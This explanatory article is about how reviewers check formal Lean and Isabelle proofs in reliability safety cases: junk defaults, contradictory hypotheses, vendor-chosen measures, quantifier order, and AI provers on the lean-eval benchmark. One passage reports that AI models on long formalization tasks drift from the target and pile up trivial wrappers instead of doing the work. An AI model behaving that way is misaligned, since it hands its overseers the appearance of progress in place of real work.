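| Mean cost of an outage, as an integral | An outage costs 2^k with probability 2^(−k), for k = 1, 2, 3, … | 0 |
| Mean length of an outage, as the long-run FAULTY fraction divided by outages per step | The service fails once and never recovers | 0 |
| Long-run average queue length, as a real-valued `limsup` | The queue grows for ever | 0 |
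| FAULTY fraction, as one natural number divided by another | The service is FAULTY on 99 of the first 100 steps | 0 |

In each case, the kernel accepts a proof that the quantity is at most 5, or at most 5%. The first two traps exist in both systems, and the other two in Lean.

In the first row, every k adds 2^k × 2^(−k) = 1 to the mean, so the mean is infinite and the integral defaults to 0. If the costs of different outages are independent, the average cost per outage grows without limit in almost every run. The reviewer should ask for a proof that the cost is integrable, or for a restatement that uses the integral for non-negative functions (`∫⁻` in Lean, `∫⁺` in Isabelle), whose value can be infinite.

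In the second row, the FAULTY fraction tends to 1 and the number of outages per step tends to 0, so the mean outage length is computed as 1/0, which Isabelle and Lean both define as 0. Proving that the denominator is positive would rule out this case.

The third row depends on how Mathlib defines the upper limit of a sequence of real numbers. The definition takes the greatest lower bound of all numbers that the sequence eventually stays below. If the averages tend to infinity, no such numbers exist, and the upper limit is 0 because Mathlib defines the greatest lower bound of the empty set of real numbers as 0. Extended real numbers, which include infinity, avoid the problem. In the last row, the fraction is 0 unless the service has been FAULTY at every step, because Lean rounds the quotient of two natural numbers down. The author has to convert the counts to real numbers before dividing.

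Careful authors use such definitions too. Morrison notes that lean-eval's definitions of entropy and Lyapunov exponents return junk values outside their intended range. The benchmark's theorems about them concern smooth maps on compact sets, where the quantities are finite, but someone who copies the definitions for a system with unbounded states no longer has that guarantee.

Some lean-eval problems also include "anti-vacuity guards", which are small theorems that should be easy to prove if the definitions are right. For example, a problem about formulas over the real numbers has a guard stating that a number is a square exactly when it is not negative. A reviewer can ask the vendor for similar theorems, such as one stating that the FAULTY fraction is 1 for a service that is always FAULTY and another stating that it is 1/2 for a service that strictly alternates. Only the second exposes the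 rounding mistake, because 100/100 is 1 even after rounding.

### Check that the hypotheses can hold together

The reviewer first needs the complete list of hypotheses, which may not all be next to the theorem. In Lean, some can come from `variable` lines far above it, but `#check` prints the whole statement. In Isabelle, a theorem inside a locale also has all the locale's assumptions.

Hypotheses that look reasonable separately can contradict each other. Suppose a vendor's theorem assumes all of the following:

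- The shift preserves the probability measure μ on runs.
- Almost every run starts OK.
- An OK service becomes FAULTY at the next step with probability 0.01.

We saw earlier that the shift does not preserve the measure if this service always starts OK, so no measure satisfies all three assumptions. The kernel would therefore accept a proof of any conclusion from them, including that the service is never FAULTY. An author could easily make this mistake by adding the second assumption to make the model more realistic.

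The best evidence that the hypotheses don't contradict each other is a formal proof that a particular system satisfies all of them. That system should be the vendor's own model, because a trivial system can show that the hypotheses are consistent without showing that they fit the service. For example, a system with a single state that never changes satisfies all the assumptions of Isabelle's `ergodic_pmpt`. The reviewer can also ask an AI prover to derive `False` from the hypotheses. The theorem is worthless if the prover succeeds, but the hypotheses may still be contradictory if it fails.

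A hypothesis can also contain the conclusion. For example, a theorem might assume that almost every run has a FAULTY fraction of 1/21 and conclude that the fraction is below 5%. The hypotheses are consistent, but the proof only has to show that 1/21 is less than 5%, and anyone who uses the theorem must still prove that the fraction is 1/21.

### Check the measure

Suppose the model of the service has a third state, OFF, which it never enters by itself and never leaves. The measure that puts all its probability on OFF is invariant and ergodic, as with the earlier DESTROYED state. Under this measure, the kernel will accept proofs that the service is never FAULTY and never gives a wrong answer.

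A statement of the form "there is an invariant measure for which the service is never FAULTY" lets the vendor choose the measure, which a statement about every invariant probability measure would prevent. In this model, almost every run under any such measure is FAULTY either 1/21 of the time or never, so the vendor could prove the 5% limit for all these measures.

As before, the real starting state should also have positive probability. Another good test is to check a claim about useful work, such as that the service is OK at least 95% of the time. This is true under the stationary distribution that gives OK probability 20/21, but false under the measure that puts all its probability on OFF.

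A proof cannot establish that the deployed service follows the model, but the service's logs can reveal a mismatch. Given the earlier variance figures, the fraction of time spent in FAULTY over 100,000 steps has a standard deviation of about 0.002. If the logs show 8% rather than about 4.8%, the transition probabilities 0.01 and 0.2 are almost certainly wrong. The reviewer should also compare the frequencies of individual transitions with the model, because different transition tables can have the same stationary distribution.

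### Check what "almost every" leaves out

A set of measure zero can contain every run that the deployed system can produce. Suppose a service picks servers at random, and its author proves a long-run guarantee for almost every sequence of independent random numbers. The deployed program uses a pseudorandom generator that calculates all its numbers from a 64-bit seed, so it can produce at most 2^64 sequences. Under the measure in the theorem, any finite set of sequences has probability zero, so the theorem guarantees nothing about these. The output of a good generator behaves like random numbers for most purposes, but this is a further assumption, which the safety case should state.

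Attackers are a more serious problem. In the earlier example of two damped matrices, the error shrinks in almost every run but grows by 40% per step if the system always picks the same matrix. An attacker who controls the choice can produce that run. If outsiders control part of the input, the claim needs to hold for every input they could choose.

The order of the quantifiers also matters. In Lean, `∀ᵐ x ∂μ, ∃ N, …` allows a different waiting time N for each run, while `∃ N, ∀ᵐ x ∂μ, …` requires one N that works for almost every run. A vendor who has proved only the first cannot guarantee a fixed deadline that applies to almost every run.

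### How much of the proof AI can write

In August 2026, van Doorn and colleagues completed the Lean proof of the norm-variation bound described in the previous section, which limits how much averages over several commuting maps can move in mean square. They wrote the main statements and their definitions by hand. AI models generated nearly all the rest within a week, under human supervision. OpenAI's Codex did most of this work, and Anthropic's Claude Code did some of the cleanup.

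The week does not include the time Van Doorn and colleagues spent preparing a detailed mathematical blueprint. They chose the statements and the structure of the proof themselves, then used an AI model to fill in routine arguments and calculate the constants. Further automated passes checked each argument for local correctness. The formalization still exposed slightly wrong values for explicit constants in some intermediate propositions, which the team corrected. They report no errors in the main theorems. In a safety proof, even a slightly wrong constant could lead to a wrong waiting time.

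Van Doorn and colleagues also report that in long formalization tasks, the models drift away from the target, create more and more trivial wrappers instead of doing the task, and leave behind a confusing collection of auxiliary statements and files. The number of theorems in a project therefore doesn't measure its progress. To limit these problems, each proof in the blueprint must name the results it uses, and may use only earlier results and standard facts, nearly all of which are already in Mathlib. People wrote the main statements and definitions, which also helps reviewers, since those are the parts they have to read.

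The lean-eval results show how quickly AI provers have improved. On an early version of the leaderboard, lean-eval listed ByteDance's Seed Prover first, with 45 solved problems. lean-eval's *Lean AI formalization leaderboard* now has Axiom Prover, from the company Axiom Math, in first place with 264. Its solved problems include several major results in ergodic theory:

- Young's theorem relates the entropy of a map of a surface (roughly, how much new information each step reveals) to the dimension of the invariant measure and the Lyapunov exponents.
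- A case of Pesin's formula gives the entropy from the exponents alone.
- The Margulis–Ruelle inequality, described earlier, was still unsolved in June 2026.
- Furstenberg's multiple recurrence theorem strengthens Poincaré's. If a state has positive probability, then for any d there is a gap n ≥ 1 such that, with positive probability, the system is in that state at steps 0, n, 2n, …, dn.
- A theorem on bilinear averages covers products of one quantity at step n and another at step P(n), where P is a polynomial.

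Axiom Prover has also proved Bourgain's polynomial ergodic theorem. In the formal statement, a map preserves a probability measure, and f is a function for which |f|^p has a finite integral for some finite p > 1. If we evaluate f along an orbit only at polynomial times, such as the squares 0, 1, 4, 9, ..., its averages converge for almost every starting point.

The statement does not give the value of the limit, which may differ from the space average even if the map is ergodic. Suppose a system repeats the cycle OK, OK, FAULTY, starting at step 0, and an inspector checks it at the square-numbered steps 0, 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. The system is FAULTY at steps 2, 5, 8 and so on, which leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. No square has this remainder, so the inspector never finds the system FAULTY, although it is FAULTY a third of the time.

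### A title and its hypotheses

The kernel does not check a theorem's title, so the title can differ from what the theorem proves. For smooth measures, according to Hasselblatt and Pesin (2008), in *Pesin entropy formula*, the formula equates the entropy with the total rate at which the system expands. lean-eval's *Pesin entropy formula (symplectic surface case)* has a title that suggests a theorem about symplectic maps of surfaces, which are maps that preserve area and orientation. Its Lean statement makes these assumptions:

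- T is a map of the plane with an inverse, and both have two continuous derivatives.
- μ is an ergodic, invariant probability measure on a compact set K, and T maps K onto itself.
- μ has dimension 2.
- The averages of the two Lyapunov exponents add up to 0.

The conclusion is that the entropy equals the average of the larger exponent.

The Lean theorem assumes that the exponents add up to 0, rather than that the map preserves area, as Morrison acknowledges in notes on the problem. Area preservation implies this assumption, because any stretching in one direction must come with equal shrinking in another. To apply the theorem to a symplectic map, a user must first prove that the exponents add up to 0.

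Preserving area would not be enough. The map that sends (x, y) to (2x, y/2) preserves area and fixes the origin. Let μ put all its probability on the origin. The exponents are ln 2 and −ln 2, but the entropy is 0 because μ is concentrated on a fixed point, so the formula would give 0 = ln 2. The assumption about dimension excludes this case. *Dimension, entropy and Lyapunov exponents* (Young, 1982) defines the dimension of a measure as the infimum of the Hausdorff dimensions of the sets of full measure. For this μ it is 0, since a single point has full measure.

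The word "surface" is also broader than the formal statement, which covers only maps of the plane. A standard textbook example sends (x, y) to (2x + y, x + y) on a torus, where only the fractional parts of the coordinates matter. This map preserves area, but the Lean theorem does not apply to it. The theorem is not vacuous, because its hypotheses hold for the smooth, ergodic, area-preserving maps of a disc that Anatole Katok constructed in 1979.

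The Pesin entry also shows why the number of solved problems can be misleading. Young's theorem, as lean-eval states it, is

entropy = (dim μ / 2) × 2λ₁(−λ₂)/(λ₁ − λ₂),

where λ₁ and λ₂ are the averages of the larger and smaller exponents. If dim μ = 2 and λ₂ = −λ₁, the right-hand side is 2λ₁²/(2λ₁) = λ₁, which is the conclusion of the Pesin entry. If λ₁ = 0, the fraction is 0/0, and here the default value of 0 happens to be correct. Anyone with a proof of Young's theorem can therefore solve the Pesin problem in a few lines, but the leaderboard counts them as two problems.

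### Do these proofs fill the gaps in the libraries?

Solving a lean-eval problem does not add a theorem to Mathlib. The benchmark checks only that a solution is correct, and explicitly not whether the code is readable or reusable. Submitters can keep their solutions private, and the benchmark publishes the others two months after accepting them. It never removes a recorded success, even if a later submission from the same user no longer proves the theorem. A leaderboard entry therefore shows that a proof once passed, but not that anyone can use it with today's Mathlib.

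Even so, the solutions may contain theorems that the libraries lack. Morrison's sketch of a proof of Young's theorem uses Oseledets' theorem, which is not in Mathlib. Axiom Prover's solution could therefore contain a Lean proof of Oseledets' theorem, unless it used a different approach. Anyone who needs that theorem in Lean could check that solution before writing a proof from scratch.

Old solutions need maintenance to stay usable. Reis's proof of Birkhoff's theorem needed hours of repairs after only a year, and its package is still on Lean 4.21, while lean-eval now supports Lean 4.35 and a release candidate of 4.36. AI-written proofs need the same maintenance. Two outside libraries that lean-eval allows in solutions currently fail its compatibility check. One uses a release candidate of Lean 4.35 instead of the final version, and the other uses a different version of Mathlib. AI will probably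 make such repairs easier, but someone still has to request them and check the results.

If a new version of Mathlib changes a definition, a theorem that uses it can still compile with the same text but mean something different. The automatic checks in lean-eval confirm that its problem statements compile with both supported versions of Lean, but not that they mean the same thing in both. After an upgrade, a reviewer should read the changed definitions and rerun the guard theorems.

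For a single safety case, a proof outside Mathlib is good enough. The author can archive it with the exact versions of Lean and Mathlib that it uses, and anyone can check it again years later. But two archived proofs that depend on different versions are hard to use together in another project, so general-purpose theorems such as Kingman's are still worth adding to a maintained library.

A safety case can also rely on AI-written libraries that nobody has read closely, as long as it uses them only inside proofs. lean-eval similarly allows solutions, but not problem statements, to import Lean Pool. A library used only in the proof cannot change what the theorem means, and the kernel checks everything the proof takes from it. The reviewer still has to read any library definitions used in the statement, whoever wrote them, because they can change its meaning.
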